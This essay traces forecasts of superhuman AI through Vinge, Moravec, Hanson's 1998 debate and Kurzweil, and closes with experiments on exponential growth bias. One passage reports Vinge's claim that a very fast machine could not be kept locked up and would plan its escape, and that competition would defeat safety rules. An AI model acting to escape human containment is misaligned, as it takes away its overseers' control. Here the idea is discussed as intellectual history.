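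Vinge described four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might "wake up", or large networks might do so together with their users. People might become so closely linked to computers that they counted as superhuman. Biologists might also improve the human brain. Vinge took the number of routes as a reason for confidence, but three of them depend directly on better hardware. In notes from 2003, reprinted in *Technological Singularity*, he added that the biological route depends on it indirectly. His forecast could therefore hold even if AI research failed, but it still depended on hardware continuing to improve.

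Vinge thought amplifying human intelligence would probably be easier than building a machine intelligence from nothing, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. In his view, a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He also thought the Internet might bring about the singularity first.

The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to Vinge that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave fixed dates. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, and in 2003 he still thought this reasonable. The abstract predicted the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, a period that ended in 2023. No superhuman intelligence of the kind he meant existed by then, but whether the means existed is harder to check. The range he gave for the event is open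 until the end of 2030.

Vinge took his hardware trend from Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*, so the two men's forecasts are not independent evidence. He also cited a workshop that the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines held in August 1992. Most participants agreed with Moravec that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. Vinge's window is almost the same. But he also expected the software to take many false starts, so self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. By that reasoning, his window should have ended some years after 2032 rather than in 2030.

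### Surprise and competition

Vinge expected many signs of the approaching singularity. Automation would take over increasingly high-level jobs, radical ideas would spread in months instead of decades, and the singularity would become a commonplace topic. But he thought the event that triggered the singularity would probably be unexpected, perhaps even to the researchers involved. He imagined them protesting that all their previous models had been "catatonic" and that they had only been adjusting some parameters.

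Vinge did not argue for this at length, but his view of software gives a reason for it. If programmers are still making false starts when hardware becomes more powerful than the brain, the first program that works will have ample computing power from the start. The last step could be a small change to a program that had achieved nothing, and hardware trends would not predict when it would happen.

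After that Vinge expected a runaway, as Good had. He argued by analogy with evolution. Natural selection has to try out each solution in the world, while people can imagine the consequences and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that could run such simulations faster still would leave people as far behind as people have left animals. He admitted that he had only analogies for what would happen in the following month or two. By 2003 he distinguished a "hard takeoff", in which the transition takes a few hundred hours, from a "soft takeoff", which lasts decades or more than a century. He thought people could plan for a soft takeoff but would find it very difficult to plan for a hard one.

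Vinge also believed that if the singularity was possible, nobody could prevent it. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids one ensures that somebody else gets it first. He thought competition would also defeat safety rules, because a machine with strict rules built into it would be less able than one without them. He didn't think people could keep such a machine locked up, either. If it thought a million times faster than its keepers, it would have a year to plan its escape in every 32 seconds that passed for them.

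The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar point about competition in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), arguing that every step towards superintelligence pays for itself, so there is no natural place to stop. These are good arguments against a ban by one country alone. They are weaker against an agreement that the main competitors can check, and neither author examined how such an agreement might work. Vinge did think that people could still influence how the singularity began, as a small push can start an avalanche, but he warned that people might not know which push was right.

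### The sign that would have counted against Vinge

Unusually for a futurist, Vinge described what the world would look like if he was wrong. A minority at the 1992 workshop suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, in which case the computers of the day might be ten orders of magnitude short of the brain. If so, or if philosophers such as John Searle were right that a computer program cannot be a mind, he expected hardware performance to level off in the early 2000s because engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. Progress would end, though people would have some very powerful computers and would probably regard the period as a golden age.

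Processor clock speeds stopped rising in about 2005, at three to four billion cycles a second, because faster chips overheated. But chip makers put more processors on each chip, and the total computing power available for a given price kept growing. Vinge's warning sign did not appear, because total computing power was still growing and clock speeds were limited by heat, not by the complexity of design. This doesn't show that he was right, since hardware could keep improving for decades without anyone learning how to make it intelligent.

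Vinge came to think this was the better objection. In *Technological Singularity* he wrote that the strongest argument against him was that people might have the raw computing power and still be unable to organise it. He half-seriously proposed a law that the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of computing power. Exponential growth in computing power would then produce only linear growth in ability, as in Lighthill's calculation about chess. He recommended watching large software projects and the use of biological methods on massively parallel computers. Neural networks running on graphics chips fit the second description well.

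### The replies of 1998

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson asked 34 people to criticise Vinge's idea. Thirteen did so, Vinge replied to them, and two weeks of open debate followed on the Extropians mailing list (Hanson 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*).

In his own comment, Hanson disputed the argument for runaway self-improvement, which usually assumed that making a mind 1% smarter stays equally hard as the mind improves. He replied that people make the easiest improvements first, so the task gets harder. Computers had made chip designers much more productive for decades without speeding up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. He also argued that a faster mind is a one-time saving in the cost of thinking, which would cause a jump in output but not permanently faster growth.

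Max More, a philosopher, expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He argued that a very fast mind would still have to wait for experiments, raise money and work with slower people and firms. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved. More didn't dispute that progress would accelerate, but thought that great gains in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries.

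Alexander Chislenko, who worked on models of computerised markets, questioned the choice of trend. Forecasters had once plotted population, then energy use, then expansion into space, and each had slowed down. He suggested that people naturally pay most attention to whichever trend is about to peak, because it is the most exciting one at the time. He also doubted that better hardware would be enough. If programmers could model a small insect in 1998, they would get "a lot of very fast insects" from a million times more speed and memory.

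The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford thought that some resistance would always stop a singularity from becoming infinite. Vinge agreed that nothing had to become infinite, but he expected superhuman minds to have their own infrastructure soon and not to depend much on the people left behind. When Bostrom asked whether he was committed to near-vertical progress, Vinge said it was only a plausible side effect of superintelligence, a view he based mostly on analogy with the past. In a message to the list, *Singularity*, Hanson objected that admitting that the transition might be slower was no substitute for an analysis showing that it would be fast.

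The argument Vinge was prepared to defend was by then quite modest. In a message also called *Singularity*, Vinge (1998) reduced it to two statements: superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and it would lead to kinds of progress that people would find harder to understand than past advances. He did not claim in either that the transition would be sudden.

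### Moravec's estimate of the brain

Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had better evidence for the hardware half of the argument. He measured computers in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated the brain's power from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understood the retina well, and robot vision programs already did a similar job. The calculation has four steps:

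1. The retina reports edges and movement at about a million points in the image, roughly ten times a second.
2. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. One image therefore takes 100 million instructions, and ten images a second take a billion, which is 1,000 MIPS.
3. The brain has a volume of 1,500 cubic centimetres, about 100,000 times that of the retina.
4. If the rest of the brain does as much computing per unit of volume as the retina, a computer needs 100 million MIPS to match it, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

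This comes to only 1,000 instructions per neuron per second, which is probably too few to simulate a real neuron. But Moravec was estimating how much computing an efficient program would need to reproduce the combined effect of about a thousand neurons.

Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. A chess program on an ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions to examine each position, so Deep Blue's 200 million positions a second were equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, or a thirtieth of the estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that the world champion, Garry Kasparov, could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, so a close match between Kasparov and Deep Blue supported the estimate.

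But nobody had measured that thirtieth; Moravec got it by dividing one of his numbers by the other. If the retina had implied a brain a hundred times as powerful, he could have supposed, no less plausibly, that Kasparov used one part in 3,000. The chess comparison also works only if playing well requires Deep Blue's brute force. In 2009 a program on a mobile phone won a tournament in Buenos Aires at grandmaster strength while examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second, a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's rate.

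Other readers questioned Moravec's extrapolation from the retina to the whole brain in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, an exchange that opens with Hanson (1998). Anders Sandberg, who later co-wrote *Sigmoids behaving badly*, noted that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. This would reduce the requirement to between 1 million and 10 million MIPS, although Sandberg, apparently by mistake, concluded that Moravec's figure was too low. His separate estimate, based on the connections between columns of neurons in the cortex, was 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

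Moravec replied that volume was a better guide than the number of neurons, since evolution can build two small neurons with the resources needed for one large one. He conceded that the retina might be unusual. Because it matters a great deal for survival, evolution may have packed more computing into it than into other tissue, which would make his figure too high. But it also has to be thin and transparent, which may have prevented the best design and made his figure too low. When a reader suggested that structures inside each neuron might also compute, Moravec answered that his method already included any contribution from them, because it started from what the whole retina achieves.

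Bostrom estimated the brain's computing power from its synapses, the connections between neurons. He multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and about 5 bits per signal, which gives about 10¹⁷ operations a second, or 100 billion MIPS. He treated this as close to an upper limit and Moravec's 10¹⁴ as the lower end, because the brain seems to use many neurons to do the same work.

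### How the date moves

If computers double in power every year, a thousandfold disagreement about the brain's computing power changes a forecast by only about ten years, because a thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings. Moravec wrote that the computers available to AI programs had reached 500 MIPS in 1998. The table shows when such computers would reach each estimate.

| Estimate of the brain | MIPS needed | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
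|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina, scaled by neurons (upper figure) | 10 million | 2012 | 2019 | 2027 |
| Retina, scaled by volume (Moravec) | 100 million | 2016 | 2024 | 2033 |
| Links between cortical columns (Sandberg) | 10 billion | 2022 | 2034 | 2047 |
| Every synapse (Bostrom) | 100 billion | 2026 | 2039 | 2053 |

Changing the doubling time from one year to two moves the date in Moravec's own estimate by 17 years. The starting point matters less. *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998), a summary page for his book *Robot*, gives just over 100 MIPS for 1997, which would make the dates only one to four years later.

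Moravec estimated that computing power for a given price doubled every two years from the 1950s to the 1970s, every 18 months in the 1980s and every year by the late 1990s. His chart of 150 computers since 1900, which resembles one that Kurzweil later made famous, curves upwards even on a logarithmic scale, which suggests that growth was faster than exponential. This need not contradict Hanson's remark that better design tools had not sped up Moore's law, because Hanson was writing about transistors rather than computing per dollar.

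Moravec nevertheless forecast human-level hardware in cheap machines in the 2020s and in home computers before 2030. These dates left some margin, since yearly doubling would give 2016. In *Ripples and Puddles* (Moravec 2000), he estimated that the brain was as powerful as about a million PCs of the time, and he expected humanlike power in thirty years. That would take twenty doublings, or one every 18 months, although he still reported that PCs doubled in power every year.

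When engineers warned in 1996 that the trend was about to end, Moravec pointed to similar warnings from the mid-1970s. Many had thought then that chips could not shrink much further, because details three micrometres wide were close to the wavelength of the light that printed them. Chip makers then adopted solutions that laboratories had developed years before, and progress sped up. Moravec expected the same to happen again. Bostrom was more cautious and thought that Moore's law was of little use for forecasting the years after 2012.

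Moravec based his date on a machine costing about $1,000, although the largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of his estimate of the brain's computing power. He saw no reason to spend $20 million on an artificial human when millions of inexpensive real humans were available. The commentator David Villa objected that if $20 million nearly bought a human-level machine, $30 million or $40 million might buy something better, which could then design its own successors. Good had made a similar argument about doubling the budget. Moravec answered that the cost would be in the hundreds of millions and that too few people found the project plausible. He preferred to work patiently "towards AI around 2020".

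### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

AI programs had disappointed people for decades even though hardware kept improving. Moravec argued that this was because AI researchers had not been getting the better hardware. Computers became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed at around 1 MIPS, which he compared to an insect's brain.

Researchers had used the gains to buy cheaper machines for more people. Moravec recalled that in the mid-1960s, when the American military funded AI generously, laboratories had $10 million supercomputers. They made do with $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations a few years later. By 1990 a low-end personal computer provided 1 MIPS for $1,000, and researchers had no reason to buy anything slower. From then on their machines improved as fast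 as everyone else's, to 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998.

On this account, AI would seem to advance suddenly without any change in the underlying rate of progress. Anyone who judged the field by its results between 1960 and 1990 would have expected very little from the next decade. Moravec used this argument against experienced AI researchers who thought intelligent machines were centuries away, and whose whole careers had fallen within the stall. He pointed to programs that had begun to read text and recognise speech, and to robots that drove across the country.

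Chess was his main exception. Computer companies lent their best machines to chess programmers for the publicity, and over forty years chess programs improved steadily from hopeless to world champion, while the number of moves they could examine rose ten-million-fold. This is decent evidence that more computing improves chess programs. It is less clear that it would have improved the rest of AI, because a chess program can always use extra computing to look further ahead, and nobody in 1970 knew an equivalent for understanding a story.

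### The rising flood

Even if machines improve steadily, most people may not notice until late. Moravec explained this with a "landscape of human competence". Arithmetic and rote memory are its lowlands, chess and proving theorems are foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are the high peaks. Evolution made people very good at the skills on the peaks because human survival depended on them. Moravec compared computing power to water slowly flooding this landscape. It covered the lowlands in the mid-twentieth century, putting human calculators and record clerks out of work but leaving most people unaffected. By 1998 it had reached the foothills, and Moravec expected it to cover the peaks within another half century.

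Moravec compared computer performance to water rising steadily over a landscape of human skills. Each group of people sees no change until the water reaches its ground. Few people work on any one patch of the lower slopes, so reports from there do not seem urgent to those on the peaks. Moravec added that people soon stop being impressed. They called computers "giant brains" in the 1950s, but a computer's arithmetic seems less intelligent because the machine is stupid at everything else.

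Moravec expected a machine's own builders to be the last to see a mind in it. Kasparov said he had met an "alien intelligence" in Deep Blue, while the team that built it did not call it intelligent and claimed only a database, a tuned scoring system and speed. If Moravec was right, the engineers closest to a system may be poor judges of how it will affect everyone else, even though they know best how it works.

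The image assumes that each skill has a fixed height, set by how much computing it needs, and that the same water level applies to all of them. Moravec could estimate heights for vision because programs had shown what was possible at each level of computing power. At 1 MIPS a robot could track a white line, at 100 MIPS it could follow a road, and at 10,000 MIPS it could pick out objects in clutter. For most other skills he had only the comparison with the brain, so nobody could map all the heights in advance.

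### Does faster hardware drive AI?

In his commentary, Hanson asked whose computer determined the rate of progress. If it was the typical researcher's, the best policy would be to dismiss most researchers and give supercomputers to the rest. If it was the best computer available to anyone in AI, Moravec had to show that this too had stayed at 1 MIPS, but Hanson thought some researchers had used much faster parallel computers before 1990.

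Moravec replied that the faster computers had been of little use. He had spent part of 1992 trying to run a robot program on the Connection Machine, a parallel computer with 4,096 processors, and never got more than about 40 MIPS from it, while his desktop workstation gave 20. He argued that dismissing researchers would also gain little. Giving the equipment of 99% of laboratories to the remaining 1% would multiply each one's computing power by a hundred, but that equaled only about seven years of normal progress, and the political fallout would probably cut funding by 90%. Hanson pointed out that, by Moravec's logic, progress would still speed up if a hundredth of the researchers received a tenth of the money.

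Moravec then built a small model in which a researcher and a basic computer each cost $100,000 a year. The computer starts at 100 MIPS, and its power doubles every year.

| Researchers | Computing power each, relative to the start | Year in which the hardware is sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 20 |
| 500 | 2 | 19 |
| 125 | 8 | 17 |
| 10 | 100 | 14 |

Cutting the field from 1,000 people to ten gains only six years, and Moravec doubted that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries in that time. He saw AI as a long process of trial and error, in which more researchers meant more lottery tickets. This was a considerable concession, because it makes the date depend on people as well as machines. Hanson replied that the model still left out how many trials the job needed and how that number depended on researchers and computing. If extra workers never got in one another's way,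 the best plan would be to stop all research and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

Hanson also suspected that Moravec had picked favourable examples. Many researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech because these fields obviously needed fast computers. They worked instead on problems they thought were limited by how many facts a program had, which faster machines would not supply. Moravec answered that Newell, Simon and McCarthy had made a "giant mistake" by copying only the conscious surface of thought, when most intelligence is unconscious and needs both enormous computing power and terabytes of knowledge. When Hanson asked whether the knowledge would arrive as fast as the hardware, Moravec granted that other bottlenecks would matter in extreme cases, but maintained that computing power determined the rate of progress under the conditions of the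 time.

Włodzisław Duch, a Polish researcher in computational intelligence, recalled that Japan's Fifth Generation project had promised machines that made huge numbers of logical inferences per second, but little had come of it. He thought that a machine needed the right structure as well as speed. Moravec replied by asking whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A mouse's brain is only a thousand times smaller than a person's, he noted, while computers had been short by a factor of a hundred million. His comparison supports the claim that scale is necessary, but it doesn't show that scale is enough. Bostrom mentioned the good counterexample of whales and dolphins, which have larger cortices than people but no human-level language.

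Bostrom forecast the hardware and software separately. Starting from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which ran at 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second, he expected the best machines to reach Moravec's figure between 2004 and 2008 and his own upper figure between 2015 and 2024. He thought AI researchers might have to wait up to another ten years for access to such power. His forecast for the software, which he called a wild guess, was that by about 2012 neuroscientists would know enough about the brain's learning rules for programmers to copy them.

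The hardware reached the predicted speeds on time. IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second by October 2005, and IBM's Summit passed 10¹⁷ in 2018. But Bostrom noted in both 2005 and 2008 that there had been no major breakthrough in general AI. He added in 2008 that he had meant only to present the case for superintelligence by 2033, and that he put the probability of that below 50%.

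### 100 million MIPS today

Consumers can now buy a computer as fast as Moravec's estimate for the human brain. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090 graphics card, which went on sale in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999, performs about 105 trillion operations a second at its peak. American consumer prices have roughly doubled since 1997, so the card costs about as much as the $1,000 machine he had in mind. It arrived before his deadline of 2030, so he was right about the decade. Growth from 500 MIPS in 1998 to the card's speed is one doubling every 18 months, slower than the yearly doubling of the late 1990s.

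The result depends on what counts as an instruction, as Sandberg had warned in 1998. A graphics card passed 100 trillion operations a second in 2018, if the count includes the low-precision arithmetic that neural networks tolerate. An ordinary desktop processor, which is closer to the machines Moravec was measuring, is still about a hundred times slower. Memory has fallen even further behind. Moravec thought that a brain held about 100 million megabytes and that computers would keep a ratio of one megabyte to each MIPS. The RTX 5090 has 32,000 megabytes, about a three-thousandth of his figure for the brain, and enough fast memory to make up the difference would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

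Hardware explains much of what happened in AI in 2012. AlexNet's designers trained it in less than a week on two graphics cards that sold for about $500 each. Together the cards had a peak speed of about 3 million MIPS, the same as Moravec's figure for Deep Blue. The training method, backpropagation, dated from the 1980s, and Bostrom had written in 1997 that it worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but scaled badly. It turned out to scale very well once researchers had enough computing power and enough labelled photographs. Moravec had predicted something close to this when he wrote that seeds "long ago alleged barren" were starting to sprout.

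Cheaper hardware explains much less of the progress since then. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 3 × 10²³ operations, several hundred thousand times as many as AlexNet. If computing per dollar doubled every 18 months, it would have grown only about fortyfold in those eight years, so most of the increase came from companies spending far more and running many chips at once. A single machine of 100 million MIPS would have needed about a century to train GPT-3. Moravec had expected AI researchers to wait until the machines were cheap, but he did foresee that a factory would train a program on a computer perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one that later ran it, and then copy the result.

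Better methods mattered too. OpenAI reported in 2020 that training a network to AlexNet's level of accuracy took 44 times less computation than it had in 2012. Hanson's point about knowledge also holds up fairly well, because language models needed an enormous amount of text, which people had put on the Internet for other reasons. But the models learned from that text through heavy computation, and nobody had to enter the facts by hand, which the knowledge-limited school had expected to be necessary.

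Machines have gained abilities in a different order from the one Moravec predicted. He expected robots with the competence of lizards by 2010, and in *Ripples and Puddles* he argued that machines would acquire perception and movement first and humanlike reasoning last. He thought reasoning programs would lack verbal common sense for decades. Language models learned to converse, write essays and program computers before any robot could reliably tidy an ordinary house.

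## 1999 to 2005: Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil plotted the growth of computing power, as Moravec had, and drew a very similar curve. He argued that it was one instance of a law covering all technology. Kurzweil had invented a machine that read print aloud to blind people and a synthesiser that imitated a grand piano. He believed most inventions fail because their timing is wrong, so he began plotting trends to work out which components would be available by the time a product was ready to sell.

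Kurzweil introduced the law of accelerating returns in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) gave a fuller version and predicted that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He thought most forecasters expected far less because they assumed the current rate would continue.

### How the law works

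Kurzweil treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. Each stage of an evolutionary process produces more capable methods, which the next stage uses. Life's first steps took billions of years, but after DNA and animal body plans appeared, later steps took millions of years and then hundreds of thousands. People then made tools and used each generation of tools to make the next, as engineers now use computers to design computers. This feedback makes the "returns" of the process, such as speed or cost-effectiveness, grow exponentially.

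As computers become more useful, people also spend more on improving them, so the growth rate itself rises. Kurzweil calls this double exponential growth.

Kurzweil accepts that every method has a limit. He uses "paradigm" to mean one approach to a problem, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip. A paradigm's performance follows an S-curve. Engineers switch to another paradigm as the old one nears its limit, and the successive S-curves add up to continuing exponential growth. This is why he thinks the limit for technology as a whole is very high.

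The essay includes a small mathematical model. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, W the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and a and b constants. Power is proportional to knowledge, and computers add to knowledge in proportion to their power:

V = aW

dW/dt = bV

Together these give dW/dt = abW, which is ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil then multiplies the second equation by N, the amount spent on computing, which grows exponentially too. If N = e^(gt), the solution is

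W = W₀ exp[(ab/g)(e^(gt) − 1)]

This is an exponential of an exponential, like Adams's formula of squares. Kurzweil printed a different solution, apparently by mistake. It multiplies out to an exponential of t², whose growth rate rises only linearly. The curve he fitted to real computers is an exponential of an exponential, so the mistake does not affect his forecasts.

In this model the acceleration comes entirely from spending. If N stops growing, the growth rate stays constant. Spending on computers can outgrow the rest of the economy for decades, but not forever. Kurzweil also assumed that a unit of computing adds as much knowledge in a mature field as in a new one, which is close to the premise that Good left unstated. He thought his assumptions were conservative, because separate innovations multiply one another's effects. But if discoveries become harder to make as knowledge accumulates,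 the first loop alone produces less than exponential growth.

### Forty-nine machines

For evidence, Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000, in constant dollars, of 49 famous calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. They span five paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, the last of which is the only one Moore's law describes. As on Moravec's chart, the points curve upwards even on a logarithmic scale. Computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2000.

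This is good evidence that growth in computing can survive a change of method, since it survived four, but much weaker evidence for a law of technology, because Kurzweil chose a field in which a successor had always appeared. In a 2005 discussion of his ideas on the economics blog Econlib, a reader named Robert Schwartz offered aircraft as a counterexample. Engineers went from the Wright brothers' first flight to the Boeing 747 in 65 years, and later airliners have only refined the design.

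Kurzweil claimed that the law applied to all technology, but most of his other examples also came from information technology. One was speech recognition, a field he had worked in. Software with a vocabulary of 1,000 words cost $5,000 in 1985, compared with $500 for 10,000 words in 1995 and $50 for 100,000 words in 2000. The number of words per dollar rose a hundredfold in the first ten years and another hundredfold in the next five. According to *Kurzweil's Law* (2005), Long Now's summary of a talk in San Francisco, he said that everything to do with information technology was doubling every 12 to 15 months and that information technology was "encompassing everything". A reader who doubts the second statement could accept all his charts but reject the claim that the law applies to all technology.

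Every 24 months, engineers fitted twice as many transistors on a chip, and the smaller circuits also ran twice as fast. Together these changes quadrupled a chip's power in two years, which accounts for the yearly doubling. The gains in speed largely ended when clock speeds stopped rising, soon after Kurzweil wrote.

His fitted formula gives about 5 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second for $1,000 in 2025. The RTX 5090 graphics card reaches only about 10¹⁴, or about 3 × 10¹⁵ at its lowest arithmetic precision. The formula gives those speeds for 2016 and 2021. Kurzweil's figure for 2025 was therefore 15 to 500 times too high, but his dates were only about three to eight years too early. He had also expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to replace flat chips, but the RTX 5090 still uses a silicon chip.

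### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil's headline figure comes from the rule that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade. He seems to have counted each decade at the rate it reaches by its end. The first decade of the century then contributes 10 years at double speed, or 20 years of progress. The second contributes 40 years and the tenth 10,240, and all ten decades together total 20,460.

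The same method gives 100 years of progress in 25 calendar years: 20 in the first decade, 40 in the second, and 40 in the next five years, at eight times the original rate. When a Nobel laureate said on a panel that self-replicating nanotechnology was a hundred years away, Kurzweil replied that it did need a hundred years of progress at the current rate, but would take only 25 years because the rate was increasing.

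This method overstates the total because it applies each decade's closing rate to the whole decade. If the rate rises continuously, the progress made in T years is (10/ln 2)(2^(T/10) − 1). A century then yields about 14,800 years of progress, and 25 years yield about 67. Reaching 100 takes about 30 calendar years. The correction is small compared with the gap between Kurzweil's estimate for the century and an estimate of 100 years of progress.

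In his next book, *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil wrote that the twentieth century had made about 20 years' worth of progress at the rate of 2000, that the world would make another 20 years' worth by 2014, and that the next 20 would take only seven years. These numbers are closer to continuous growth, which takes 12.5 years for the first 20 years' worth after 2000 and 6.6 for the second. They don't fit the closing-rate method, which reaches the first 20 by 2010.

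The Long Now summary makes a larger mistake by comparing the next century with the *last* 20,000 years of history. If the rate of progress doubles every decade, all progress before 2000 amounts to about 14 years at the 2000 rate, and the world would have made as much progress again by 2010.

To test any of these figures, we need to define a year of progress. That means choosing something to count, measuring how much of it the world achieved in 2000, and measuring later years in the same unit. The choice of what to count greatly affects the result, even if everyone accepts Kurzweil's data. The table applies three measures to the whole century. The last two use the curve he fitted to his 49 machines.

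| Measure of progress | Years of progress from 2000 to 2100, at the rate of 2000 |
|---|---|
| Paradigm shifts, if their rate doubles every decade | 14,800 |
| Doublings of computing power per dollar | 200 |
| Calculations per second added for $1,000 | 10⁴⁹ |

On the fitted curve, the doubling time fell from about four years in 1900 to 1.2 in 2000. The number of doublings a year therefore rose only 3.4-fold in a century, whereas a rate that doubled every decade would have risen a thousandfold. The absolute gain in calculations per second grew far faster than either rate. We can't determine from the data which of these measures is "progress".

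Kurzweil meant the first measure, the rate of paradigm shifts. But his examples fit a doubling of that rate every decade only over a short period. He wrote that a paradigm shift took a century or two in AD 1000 and only a few years in 2000. If a shift took four years in 2000 and the time had halved every decade, a shift in 1900 would have taken more than 4,000 years. He also said that the acceleration was speeding up, so the rule might apply only to recent decades.

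The milestone charts in the 2005 book, which start at the origin of life, allow a rough test. They show 14 years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. If milestones were arriving at that rate in 1990 and the rate has doubled every decade since, about eleven more developments of the same importance should have appeared by 2026. The smartphone and the large language model are reasonable candidates, but people would probably argue about the other nine. Even Theodore Modis, a physicist whose list of milestones Kurzweil used, came to reject Kurzweil's conclusion.

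### Why change seems to come from nowhere

Kurzweil thought that even people who had seen progress speed up would take the intuitive linear view of the future, because they get used to each new pace and remember the most recent years best. A short stretch of an exponential curve also looks straight, so recent experience seems to confirm the linear view. In the 2005 book he added "scientist's pessimism", the tendency of scientists absorbed in the difficulties of a current problem to forget that they will have better tools for the next one.

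Kurzweil's favourite example was the Human Genome Project. He wrote that in 1990 biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the genome, and that many thought the rest would take a century or longer. If the work had doubled every year, they would have finished about 10% after ten years and the whole genome in the fourteenth. The project finished slightly ahead of its fifteen-year schedule. But a strictly linear forecast would have been 10,000 years, so the biochemists who said a century had already allowed for a hundredfold improvement in speed. They were underestimating the growth rate rather than ignoring growth.

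In the 1980s the Internet went from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes in two years, and few people outside the field noticed. A decade later it went from 20 million to 80 million, also in two years. The growth rate was the same, but the second increase added a thousand times as many nodes and seemed sudden.

Kurzweil also told the story of the inventor of chess, who asked the emperor of China for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third and so on. After 32 squares the emperor owed about four billion grains, roughly the harvest of one large field. The full board requires 18 million trillion grains, nearly all of them on the second half. By Kurzweil's count, computers had doubled in performance slightly more than 32 times since the Second World War, which put them at the start of the second half of the board.

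The halfway point of the chessboard has no special place in the mathematics. Every square holds one more grain than all the earlier squares combined, so someone at the tenth square could equally say that the real growth was about to start. The "knee of the curve", Kurzweil's term for the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable, has no special place either, because its position on a graph depends on the scale of the axes. The emperor became alarmed when he did because the pile had grown large compared with his stores.

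People likewise notice a technology when it is large compared with something outside it, such as the number of people who could use it, and by then it may be close to its limit. The Internet had about 70 million hosts in 2000. If that number had doubled every year, it would have passed 70 billion by 2010, but it reached only about 730 million. Kurzweil was right that anyone with the early data could have predicted the boom of the 1990s, but someone who first noticed the growth during the boom and extrapolated it would have greatly overestimated later growth.

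### Experiments on exponential growth bias

Psychologists had been testing this intuition for decades. In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index that rose over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked them to estimate its value five years later without calculating. The index grew about 2.7-fold each year, so the answer was about 22,000. Ninety per cent of the subjects gave less than half that. Extending the last year's gain in a straight line would have given only 613.

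Wagenaar and H. Timmers described the error more precisely in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (1978). People behaved as though they were multiplying by a constant factor, but typically used less than a fifth of the true exponent. For the pollution index, this would give a forecast of a few hundred, no better than the straight line. Showing people more of the series did not help, but showing them its inverse did, for example land per person instead of people per square kilometre. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), about a quarter of the subjects who saw falling numbers extrapolated them correctly.

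Hundreds of later papers cite the 1975 experiment, but Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, presents it as flawed research that became influential. One problem is that a sensible person might doubt that pollution could rise 150-fold in five years, even if extrapolating from the first five numbers gives that result.

The bias also appears to affect how people handle money. *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) found that more biased households borrow more, save less, and benefit more from financial advice than otherwise similar ones. A companion paper, *Fuzzy Math and Red Ink*, reported that when a series of loan payments implied an annual interest rate of 50%, the typical consumer guessed about thirty percentage points too low. This is a less direct test than the pollution index, because people can also guess too low by forgetting that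 the debt shrinks every month. Someone who borrows $1,000 at 50% and repays it in twelve equal monthly instalments pays about $290 in interest, which looks like a 29% rate if the full $1,000 is treated as owed all year.

The COVID-19 pandemic let researchers test people on exponential growth that affected their lives. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies of Americans, run in the second half of March 2020. The researchers first asked participants how many cases the country had had on each of the previous five days. Participants underestimated the growth by 45.7%, guessing too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. They made this error even though they were recalling recent days, not forecasting.

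The bias was easier to reduce than earlier work had suggested. In Lammers and colleagues' second study, a three-sentence warning that cases were doubling every three days made people's estimates more accurate. In the third, participants learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then forecast the total 15 days ahead. Those who worked it out in three-day steps gave final estimates 173% higher than those who estimated the total directly. Five doublings would have multiplied American cases by 32, but in the 15 days after 23 March they rose about ninefold, partly because people stayed at home. Allowing for some slowing would therefore have improved the forecast.

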